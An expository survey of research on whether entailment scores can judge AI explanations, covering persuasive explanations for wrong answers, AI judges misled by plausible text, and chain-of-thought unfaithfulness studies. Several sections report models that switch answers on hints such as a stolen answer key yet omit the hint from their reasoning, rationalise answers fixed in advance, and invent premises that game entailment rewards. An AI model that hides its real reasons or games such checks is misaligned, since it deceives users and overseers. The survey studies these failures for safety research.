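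## Fluent explanations that support wrong answers

A better NLI model would make fewer of these errors but would more reliably accept dolphin explanation (d). That explanation relies on the false premise that every sea animal with fins is a fish, and an entailment test does not check whether its premises are true.

### False premises, selected evidence and changed questions

If a logically valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. So an explanation of a wrong answer can pass a strict entailment test only if it contains a false statement. But textual entailment also covers conclusions that are only very likely, so an explanation can pass the usual test and support a wrong answer even if every statement in it is true. Here are three ways to argue that a dolphin is a fish.

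| Fault | Explanation | Can an NLI test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Every sea animal with fins is a fish. Dolphins are sea animals with fins." | No |
| Selected evidence | "Dolphins live in the sea, have fins and are shaped much like tuna." | Yes if the test is strict, but a looser one may accept it |
| Changed question | "People once called any animal that swam in the sea a fish, and dolphins swim in the sea." | Only if the hypothesis makes clear what the question meant |

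The facts about fins and shape are true, and most animals that fit the description are fish. The explanation misleads because it omits milk and lungs. An NLI model can detect that the stated facts don't establish the answer, but it can't identify what the writer left out. A strict threshold would reject this explanation, but it would also reject honest explanations whose evidence is inconclusive.

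The last explanation is about how people used a word, so a good NLI model should label the pair neutral if the hypothesis is "Biologists classify dolphins as fish." The shorter hypothesis "The answer is fish" leaves out the question, so the model cannot detect that the explanation addresses a different one.

### Explanations that match the answer but not the facts

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had four language models answer questions and explain their answers, then measured how often the explanations matched the answers without being true to the source. They called an explanation *consistent* if it entailed the answer and *factual* if it agreed with the text supplied with the question.

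One of their datasets has questions about invented facts. For example, given that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, the question is who hangs out with a student. The correct reasoning is always known, so a program could check both properties. For the other two datasets, e-SNLI and a set of difficult questions about Wikipedia passages, the researchers judged the explanations themselves. They did not rate factuality on e-SNLI, where explanations often depend on common sense. The table gives the results for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

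| Dataset and order of writing | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| Invented facts, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| Wikipedia questions, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| Wikipedia questions, explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| e-SNLI, answer first | 62.0% | not rated | 98.8% |

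In the first row, 95% of the explanations would have passed a perfect entailment test, although 45% of the answers were wrong. On e-SNLI, nearly all the explanations would have passed, so the test would not have helped find the 38% of answers that were wrong.

One of the Wikipedia questions asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's best-known manga has. According to the passages, publishers collected the chapters of this manga, *Seito Shokun!*, into 24 volumes. The passages also include a decoy title with 64. InstructGPT explained that *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters and answered 64. The explanation entails the answer, but its premise is wrong.

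Factuality was usually the better guide to whether an answer was right. In the first row of the table, factual explanations went with correct answers and non-factual ones with wrong answers in 89.6% of cases, compared with 57.2% for consistency. Consistency did better only in the second row, at 68.8% to 66.5%. These models are old, and the strongest of the four, text-davinci-002, was already much better at explaining its answers. When it answered first on the invented facts, 83.2% of its explanations were factual and 96.4% were consistent.

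### How people respond

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) studied whether explanations help people spot a system's mistakes. Online workers saw or heard 40 questions with the system's answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to accept each answer. They earned a bonus for accepting a correct answer and lost the same amount for accepting a wrong one.

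The explanations, mostly taken from Wikipedia, helped overall. Workers who heard only the answers judged 57.2% of them correctly, compared with 68.1% for workers who also heard how confident the system was and 77.6% for those who had a Wikipedia passage on the screen. But even the last group accepted about 30% of the wrong answers.

González and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of the errors to explanations that sounded plausible but did not answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, citing as evidence that he was a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. Another 30% to 35% of errors came from shared wording. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and cited a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. Many workers accepted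 the answer, a mistake much like BERT's when it treats shared words as entailment.

A good NLI model would catch both of these examples. The sentence about Saint Anthony doesn't settle the question, and the sentence about baseball contradicts the answer. Retrieved evidence of this kind is usually true, so when it accompanies a wrong answer, the problem is often that it doesn't support that answer.

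Explanations are harder to reject when a language model writes them to support a particular answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had three commercial models argue for wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions from ECQA. Online workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, both before and after reading the explanation. They also rated whether the explanation was factually correct.

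| Model that wrote the explanation | Convincing before | Convincing after | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The workers gave their starting ratings before reading anything by the models, so the gap between 2.96 and 3.74 probably reflects differences between groups of workers. Wrong answers explained by GPT-4 still had the lowest rating afterwards, so the results don't show that GPT-4 was the most persuasive.

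The wrong answers were also plausible, because Ajwani and colleagues deliberately chose the second-best option for each question. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of, and "trouble" counts as a wrong answer. Someone who finds "trouble" more convincing after reading an argument for it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

The ratings for factual correctness matter more for an entailment test. Workers gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5, so they evidently found few false premises. The explanations must have persuaded mainly by selecting and framing facts. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the persuasion strategies in each explanation. By its labels, 90% of GPT-4's explanations on the common-sense questions presented the chosen answer as better than the alternatives, 79% used selective evidence and 67% presented facts selectively.

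On a second set of problems, taken from SNLI, more than 90% of the explanations reframed the question. In one pair, the premise describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and the hypothesis is that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The correct label is entailment, but GPT-4 argued for "neutral" because the hypothesis leaves out details such as the boys' clothes. Its explanation addressed whether the hypothesis is a complete summary of the premise instead of whether it follows from the premise.

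These frequencies depend on one language model's labels. The researchers did not label explanations of correct answers, which they expect would contain the same strategies. Good explanations also select evidence, so a high rate of selective evidence is not a sign that an answer is wrong.

Ajwani and colleagues repeated the ratings with three open language models, and the results were unreliable. For the wrong answers to the common-sense questions, Vicuna's average rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral's stayed at about 2.6. Each model's published averages are nearly identical for all three explanation writers, which would be unlikely if the ratings depended on what the explanations said. The three models' ratings barely agreed with one another, and none correlated significantly with the human ratings. The human raters also agreed poorly with each other.

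### How AI judges respond

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment with AI judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. For the main set of 180 questions, GPT-5.4 mini gave 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers then changed the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same.

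A *plain* explanation justifies the answer in ordinary language. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with its answer. A *persuasive* explanation rewrites that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques. Fourteen models that can read images judged whether each answer was correct, without seeing the official answer.

The table gives the average results. The last two columns are calculated from the average rejection rates, so they differ slightly from the study's own averages over judges.

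| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

A plain explanation lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. Deliberate persuasion had no greater effect. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered the rejection rate.

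The symbols d′ and c come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a judge's ability from a judge's leniency. Suppose that each answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it is, and that the judge accepts every answer above some threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the threshold is c, which is zero midway between the averages and negative if the judge is lenient. The formulas are

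d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The explanations lowered c substantially, by 0.39 to 0.45 in the study's averages, while the small rise in d′ could be due to chance. The judges therefore accepted more right and wrong answers without clearly getting better at telling them apart. Cai and colleagues describe this as a lower bar for acceptance. But c and d′ would change in the same way if the bar stayed put and the explanations made right and wrong answers look better by the same amount, so the result doesn't show which happened.

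Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judge's gain on right answers nearly cancelled its loss on wrong ones. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the judge lost nearly a third of its ability to reject wrong answers.

Judges also reversed confident verdicts. When given a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they called "definitely incorrect" without one. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, since judges also reversed 10% of such verdicts when the added text was an empty template. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the rest. The judges answered 93.2% of 70 easier questions correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

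The effect differed greatly between judges. The rate at which the eight open models rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points on average. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers with no explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 38.5%, although explanations misled it on a second dataset. The commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the main figures may overstate the problem for a judge that reasons longer. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers in a variant where judges reasoned before deciding.

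Telling judges to be conservative raised the average rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with persuasive explanations, and having them answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The results varied by judge, with the conservative instruction raising the rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and lowering it by 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B.

### Entailment scores for the same explanations

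Cai and colleagues also gave the explanations to a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. The premise was the explanation, and the hypothesis was "The answer is" followed by the proposed answer. For comparison, they included chains of thought taken from other questions and an empty template about examining the image carefully, with no specific details. The last column gives the average change in c; a negative number means judges became more lenient.

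| Text added to the answer | Average entailment score | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 0.695 | −0.39 |
| Persuasive explanation | about 0.60 | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought | 0.489 | −0.45 |
| Chain of thought from another question | 0.032 | +0.95 |
| Empty template | 0.002 | +0.08 |

The NLI model separated text about the proposed answer from unrelated text, as a test of support should, but this does not protect against misleading explanations. An entailment filter would remove the irrelevant and empty texts, which made judges stricter, and keep the texts that made judges more lenient, because those scored high.

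Each published average pools all 180 answers, so the scores don't show whether explanations of wrong answers score lower than explanations of right ones. They might, for instance because GPT-5.4 mini may be worse at writing valid arguments for wrong answers. Separate averages for the 96 wrong and 84 right answers would show whether the scores differ.

It is also unclear how much the reasons in the explanations contribute to the high scores. The hypothesis leaves out the question, and the NLI model is not given the image. One plain explanation, about which country had the second-lowest income on a chart, includes the statement that Ethiopia is the correct choice. That statement alone entails "The answer is Ethiopia." The empty template does not contain the answer, and a text borrowed from another question normally doesn't either. The scores may therefore partly measure whether the text states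 the answer, which is the problem with circular explanations. An empty template with the answer added at the end would have been a useful comparison.

### Checking premises against evidence

The fault in (d) is a false premise, so the obvious remedy is to check the premises separately. Ye and Durrett tried this on their passages of invented facts. Their program went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and rejected each one whose explanation contained a sentence that wasn't in the passage. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

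Exact matching works there only because the explanations copy whole sentences. For the Wikipedia questions, Ye and Durrett counted shared words. They scored each sentence of an explanation by the share of its words that appeared in the best-matching paragraph, and gave the explanation the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. Adjusting the system's confidence with this score made it somewhat better at choosing which questions to answer. But *Seito Shokun!* has 24 volumes in the passage and 64 in the explanation, an error that would barely change the score. Ye and Durrett suggest that a strong entailment model could check explanations against their sources, with the source as the premise and the explanation as the hypothesis.

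*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks each step while the model is still writing. Each step must state one relation between two things, such as that Danielle is a student. A separate 8-billion-parameter verifier compares the step with the supplied passages and the earlier steps. If the step fails, the verifier describes the error and the original model tries again, up to three times. Across five open models and three sets of questions that require combining facts, average accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. When each model checked its own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, so the gain depended on a separate verifier.

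The test conditions were favourable because Kwon and colleagues always included the passages needed to answer the question and excluded questions whose answers they could not trace through those passages (3% to 14% of each validation set). Without such passages, someone checking the rule that every sea animal with fins is a fish would first have to find a reliable source.

Checking whether premises are true also does little to catch selective use of evidence. "Dolphins live in the sea, have fins and are shaped much like tuna" would pass, as would most of GPT-4's explanations in the study by Ajwani and colleagues, if the raters were right about their accuracy. A strict entailment test could still reject these explanations because they don't settle the answer, so the two checks work best together.

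### Asking the model whether it believes its premises

If no source is available, one can ask the model itself. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a question-answering system around this idea. (It is the system behind the Entailer dataset in Sanyal and colleagues' benchmark.) For each possible answer, the system does the following:

1. **State the answer.** Turn the question and answer into a hypothesis, *H*.
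2. **Write premises.** Generate several sets of statements that might entail *H*.
3. **Score belief.** Ask the model how likely each premise *p* is to be true, giving s_d(*p*).
4. **Score the step.** Ask whether the premises entail *H*, regardless of whether they are true, giving s_e.
5. **Combine.** Multiply the scores and keep the best set.
6. **Go deeper.** Try to prove each premise in the same way, and keep the longer proof if it raises the score.

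The system then chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof. For one step with premises p₁ to p_n, the score is

s(*H*) = s_d(p₁) × … × s_d(p_n) × s_e

The table applies the formula to three of the dolphin explanations, with invented scores.

| Explanation | Belief in the premises | Entailment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) milk, for "mammal" | 0.97 and 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| (d) fins, for "fish" | 0.05 and 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
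| (e) ships, for "mammal" | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An entailment score alone would accept (d), and a belief score alone would accept (e). The product rejects both and keeps (a).

Tafjord and colleagues needed bad arguments to train the two scores separately, so they had an early version of the system write proofs of wrong answers. One proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Online workers then judged separately whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion followed.

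The finished Entailer system's accuracy was 75.2% on one set of science questions and 75.4% on another, about the same as when the model judged the answers directly (75.2% and 74.1%). The benefit was in the explanations. For correct answers, raters said the conclusion clearly followed in more than 70% of Entailer's explanations, compared with 34% for an earlier system. They judged about 90% of the premises in Entailer's explanations true.

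The check fails if the model rates a false statement as true. On one question, Entailer concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together, since deserts have little water and plants must crowd together as water decreases. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false, and the model rated it as true. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the proof method got wrong but the model's direct judgment got right. False premises rated as true caused 33% of these failures. In another 20%, the explanation nearly repeated the answer, so a model that rated the answer as true would naturally rate the explanation as true too.

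A model's agreement with its own outputs is also not a sign of reliability. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce outputs and then judge whether those outputs met the original requirements. The models that agreed with themselves more often were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across only ten models, and self-agreement doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. But it suggests that a model's approval of its own premise is weak evidence that the premise is true.

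### Comparing explanations for rival answers

A single explanation gives only one side of the case. Valentino and colleagues found that even many human explanations of correct answers did nothing to rule out the alternatives. Ajwani and colleagues recommend having a model argue for several answers so that a reader can see what each argument leaves out. For example, a reader is much more likely to miss a fact about milk if no explanation argues for "mammal".

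We can't choose between the arguments by entailment score alone. Explanation (a) entails "mammal" and (d) entails "fish", so both should score close to 1. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combines entailment with belief to break such ties. A language model explains why a statement is true and why it is false, then judges whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If it calls both true, its judgment is unreliable, so the method prompts it for explanations of that explanation and drops any branch that never reaches a consistent judgment.

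For an explanation *E* that the model consistently judges true, the strength of belief is

w = [P(true | E) − P(true | not E)] / [P(true | E) + P(true | not E)]

An NLI model adds the relations between statements, each with a weight of 1. Finally, a MAX-SAT solver finds the combination of true and false labels that satisfies the greatest total weight.

Suppose the statement is "A dolphin is a fish." The model gives explanation (d) a probability of 0.7 of being true and its negation 0.3, so w = 0.4. For the explanation about milk, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so w = 0.9. The NLI model labels (d) as entailing the statement and the explanation about milk as contradicting it. Each of these two relations has a weight of 1, so the total weight is 0.4 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 3.3. Labeling the statement true means rejecting the explanation about milk, which leaves 2.4. Labeling it false means rejecting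 (d), which leaves 2.9. The solver therefore labels the statement false, although (d) is a valid argument that the model rated more likely true than false.

With an early version of GPT-3, the method reached 72.5% accuracy on Com2Sense, a set of paired common-sense statements, compared with 61.4% for a majority vote among many chains of thought. On two other datasets, it beat the best competing prompting method by about 9 and 10 points. Accuracy on Com2Sense fell to 68.4% when the model wrote explanations without being assigned an answer to defend, and to 65.6% when a measure based on the language model's own probabilities replaced the NLI model. The NLI model was therefore more useful for judging how explanations relate to one another than it could have been for approving them one at a time.

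The method still leaves some persuasive errors. Jung and colleagues had experts rate the explanations that the solver had labelled true for 50 questions it got wrong. For 42% of these questions, the experts rated all the explanations as factual. Many of the questions had no clear-cut answer, so there could be a good case for the other side.

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations* (2023) found that models trained to prefer one plausible explanation can become overconfident when two are plausible, which is a reason not to force a choice between them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected ratings of an answer's plausibility after presenting arguments for it, against it or both, and found that the arguments swayed both people and language models. A comparison of explanations may therefore reflect how well a model argued for each answer instead of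 the evidence.

### Using support as a training target

A model that has given a wrong answer can raise its support score by correcting the answer, inventing a premise that entails the wrong answer, repeating that answer in other words, or using phrases that the scoring model happens to rate highly. Only correcting the answer is an improvement. An entailment score gives full marks to an invented premise that entails the answer, so a reward based on that score alone is no higher for true premises than for false ones.

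The training method CoRA raised Gemma's support score on medical questions far more than its accuracy. But CoRA also rewards correct answers, and its judge considers facts, so it doesn't test the effect of rewarding entailment alone. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023) used several rewards to train a model to write explanations. Its human raters separately judged whether an explanation leads to the correct answer and whether it makes sense on its own, so their ratings would show whether one quality improved at the expense of the other.

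Adding Entailer's belief scores to the reward would penalise (d), at least while those scores reflect the fact that some sea animals with fins are not fish. But if the same model supplies the scores, training could change them. A separate verifier with access to evidence would be harder to influence, though it would still accept true facts that were chosen selectively.

Researchers don't yet know whether training on entailment scores makes wrong answers more persuasive, but JUPE's design could help them find out. They could train two copies of a model, one with a reward for support and one without, and have both explain the same fixed set of right and wrong answers. Judges would then accept or reject each answer. If they accepted more wrong answers with the rewarded copy's explanations, and d′ was no higher, the reward would have made the explanations more convincing but not more informative.

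## Why support for an answer does not show how the model reached it

Suppose two models answer "mammal" to the dolphin question and both give explanation (a), the complete argument about milk. The first model relied on the facts about milk and would have answered differently without them. The second model's prompt included a note that a professor thinks the answer is "mammal", and the model would have given whatever answer was in the note. Explanation (a) is faithful for the first model but not for the second. But an NLI model receives the same premise and hypothesis in both cases, so it returns the same entailment score.

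The same is true of any score that depends only on the explanation and the answer, including one that checks whether the premises are true. A judge shown the whole prompt would see the note but could not tell whether the model used it.

A faithful explanation can also score badly. If the second model had written "I chose 'mammal' because a professor's note said so," it would have reported the real cause. But a professor's opinion doesn't entail that a dolphin is a mammal, so this explanation should score lower than (a). Rewarding a model for high entailment scores would favour the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one.

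### When a failure to support the answer is evidence

One might reply that a low score is at least evidence of unfaithfulness, because if the stated reasons don't lead to the answer, something else must have. This is correct only if unfaithful explanations fail the test more often than faithful ones:

P(fails | unfaithful) > P(fails | faithful)

A faithful explanation can fail the test because it leaves out a premise, as (b) does, or because it accurately reports bad reasoning. Unfaithful explanations may rarely fail, since a model that already has an answer can pick premises to fit it. When InstructGPT answered first in Ye and Durrett's experiments, its explanation could not have produced the answer, although it could still have described the cause correctly. Compared with explanations written before the answer, these entailed the answer more often on the invented facts but less often on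 the Wikipedia questions.

An explanation that supports a different answer is stronger evidence that the model reached its answer some other way than an explanation that merely leaves a gap. In Sanyal and colleagues' study, for example, a chain about the digestive system ended with "excretory". If the model can normally draw such a simple conclusion, it probably didn't get "excretory" from what it had written.

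### Explanations that conflict with each other

Some problems appear only when several explanations from one model are compared. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for contradictory explanations from a model trained on e-SNLI. For each explanation, they created statements that conflicted with it, for example by deleting "not". A second model then generated a new hypothesis that might lead the first model to produce one of those statements. They ran the first model on the new hypothesis and checked whether its explanation exactly matched one of the conflicting statements.

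In one case, the premise was that a man in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment, with the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. For the hypothesis that he is outside, it predicted contradiction, with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside. Each explanation supports its own label, so testing them separately would not show that the explanations contradict each other.

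Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 conflicting pairs, 540 of them distinct. The researchers judged 82 of 100 sampled hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic conflicts, or 4.5% of the examples. The 4.5% figure is the success rate of one search method, so it doesn't show how often the model contradicts itself in normal use. The researchers found no conflicts when they searched by hand.

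A conflict between two explanations also doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model might detect a dog in a picture when asked one question and miss it when asked another. "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" would then both be faithful reports of an unreliable process. This is plausible for the snowboarding model, which predicted each label from its explanation alone.

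### Cues that explanations leave out

A more direct test is to plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The features changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

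Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to three other language models. The table covers the 10,276 answers that changed in response to a written hint.

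| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

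By Claude's judgments, the average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because the professor's opinion can appear in a chain without being given as a reason for the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous and the model may have changed. The study also had no control runs that added a neutral sentence, so some answers may have changed by chance. This matters most for the first hint, which changed only about 11% of answers.

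The final response can be less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but final responses are often short and may leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the response often won't learn about the hint.

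Whether a model acknowledges a cue also depends on how and where the cue is given. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested whether 15 models stated a commitment to act on a preference, rather than only mentioning it. All 15 did so less often when the preference was implicit, and less often when it came from a tool's output instead of the user's message.

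Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it omits a cue. They gave hints to three small models. When a model's answer changed after a hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then replaced those chains with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so some of the chains had influenced the answer despite omitting the hint.

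They also sampled many chains per question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. But even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. When the hint was in metadata or visual markers, extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention. Their distinction is fair, but a single chain that omits the main reason misleads someone who reads it to find out why the model answered "fish", whatever the omission is called.

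### Confirmation bias in chains of thought

A model's initial leaning can act like a planted cue. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the probabilities that three models gave to each option before writing any reasoning. They used entropy to measure the strength of this initial belief:

H = −(1 / log *n*) × the sum of P(Aᵢ) log P(Aᵢ) over all *n* options

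H is 0 if the model is certain of one option and 1 if it considers them all equally likely.

A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI then scored each reasoning step for entailment. The step was the premise, and each hypothesis was a template, such as "the sentence is talking about" or "the answer is", followed by an option. The scores, averaged over the steps, measured how much of a chain discussed an option and how openly it stated a conclusion.

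When Mistral-7B had a strong initial belief about a common-sense question, its chains of thought tended to be shorter, to focus more on the favoured answer and less on the alternatives, and to support the initial answer. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to keep an existing belief. But the same pattern could also arise because some questions are easy and need little discussion. The correlations are between averages for groups of questions, which makes them look stronger than they would for single questions.

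A second experiment provides better evidence. Wan and colleagues gave Mistral reasoning chains from another model, OLMo2-7B, that supported a different answer from Mistral's initial one. Mistral adopted the chain's answer 83% of the time when its initial belief was weak and 51% of the time when it was strong, so its answer depended partly on a belief that does not appear in the explanation. The researchers found this bias by measuring the belief separately from the NLI scores, which measure only the text.

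### Explanations written after the answer is fixed

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted the final answers of five small models from their internal activity just before the chain of thought began. They based the predictions on the average difference in that activity between "yes" and "no" cases. The AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case, was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three tasks. It was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most.

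Being able to predict an answer doesn't prove that the model has settled on it, since the reasoning might have led there anyway. The researchers therefore added the same "yes" or "no" pattern to the model's activity as it wrote. This changed answers more often than adding random patterns of equal size. GPT-5-mini then sorted the explanations of the new, wrong answers into these categories:

| | Answer follows from the premises | Answer does not follow |
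|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of confabulation, the altered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a false sports story seem plausible. This explanation would pass an entailment test, even though the researchers had caused the answer by adding a pattern to the model's activity. The test would reject explanations that do not entail the answer, and Cox and colleagues argue that in those cases the answer bypassed the written reasoning. However, they kept adding the pattern while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have altered that choice directly. The method also had little success changing answers in the one reasoning model they tried.

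Larger reasoning models can also settle on an answer before their text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from internal activity long before a monitor could identify them from the text, especially on easy factual questions. But backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal belief shifted substantially, so parts of the text reflected real uncertainty.

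Sometimes the answer is fixed by design. To create training data, developers give a model a question and its answer and ask for the reasoning in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much such reasoning depends on the answer in three ways: the words they share, how predictable the answer becomes from the reasoning, and how much seeing the answer guides the writing. The last is the average, over every word or word fragment, of

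H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far)

where H is the model's uncertainty. Higher scores in the table mean more dependence.

| Instruction to the model | Shared words | Guidance while writing | Answer predictable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
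| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but made the writing depend more on the answer, so measuring overlap alone would have made the instruction seem helpful. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep the answer in mind to avoid stating it.

### Changing the explanation or the input

To test faithfulness, one has to change something and observe the model again, for example by changing the explanation to see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues replaced chains of thought with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they instead gave the models a chain containing a mistake that pointed to the other answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. The models could answer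 without their reasoning but would still follow bad reasoning when given it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also distinguishes whether a model needs its chain from whether a wrong chain constrains what it writes next.

An answer that stays the same when the reasoning is removed or altered is hard to interpret. A capable model may not need the reasoning to reach the right answer, or it may detect a planted mistake and ignore it. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that answers depended more on the reasoning as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then less in larger models. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, questioned whether this pattern held beyond the one model family tested.

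Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of single steps without editing them. They had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's *advantage* is

P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

In one geometry solution, two steps began by raising a possible error. The first had no effect, but the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models trained to find the important steps from the text alone reached only 10–20% of the best score possible with such noisy measurements when the final answer was right, and about half of it when the answer was wrong. A step can also be essential to an argument but have zero advantage if the model would almost always have written something equivalent.

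The other option is to change the input in a way that, according to the explanation, should matter. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, using a model that compares sentences with photographs. In one example, the hypothesis is that people are playing the piano, the label is contradiction, and the explanation is that they are playing woodwind instruments instead. If that explanation is faithful, changing the hypothesis to "There are people playing woodwind instruments" should change the label to entailment. If the model still predicts contradiction, the explanation does not reflect how it reached its answer.

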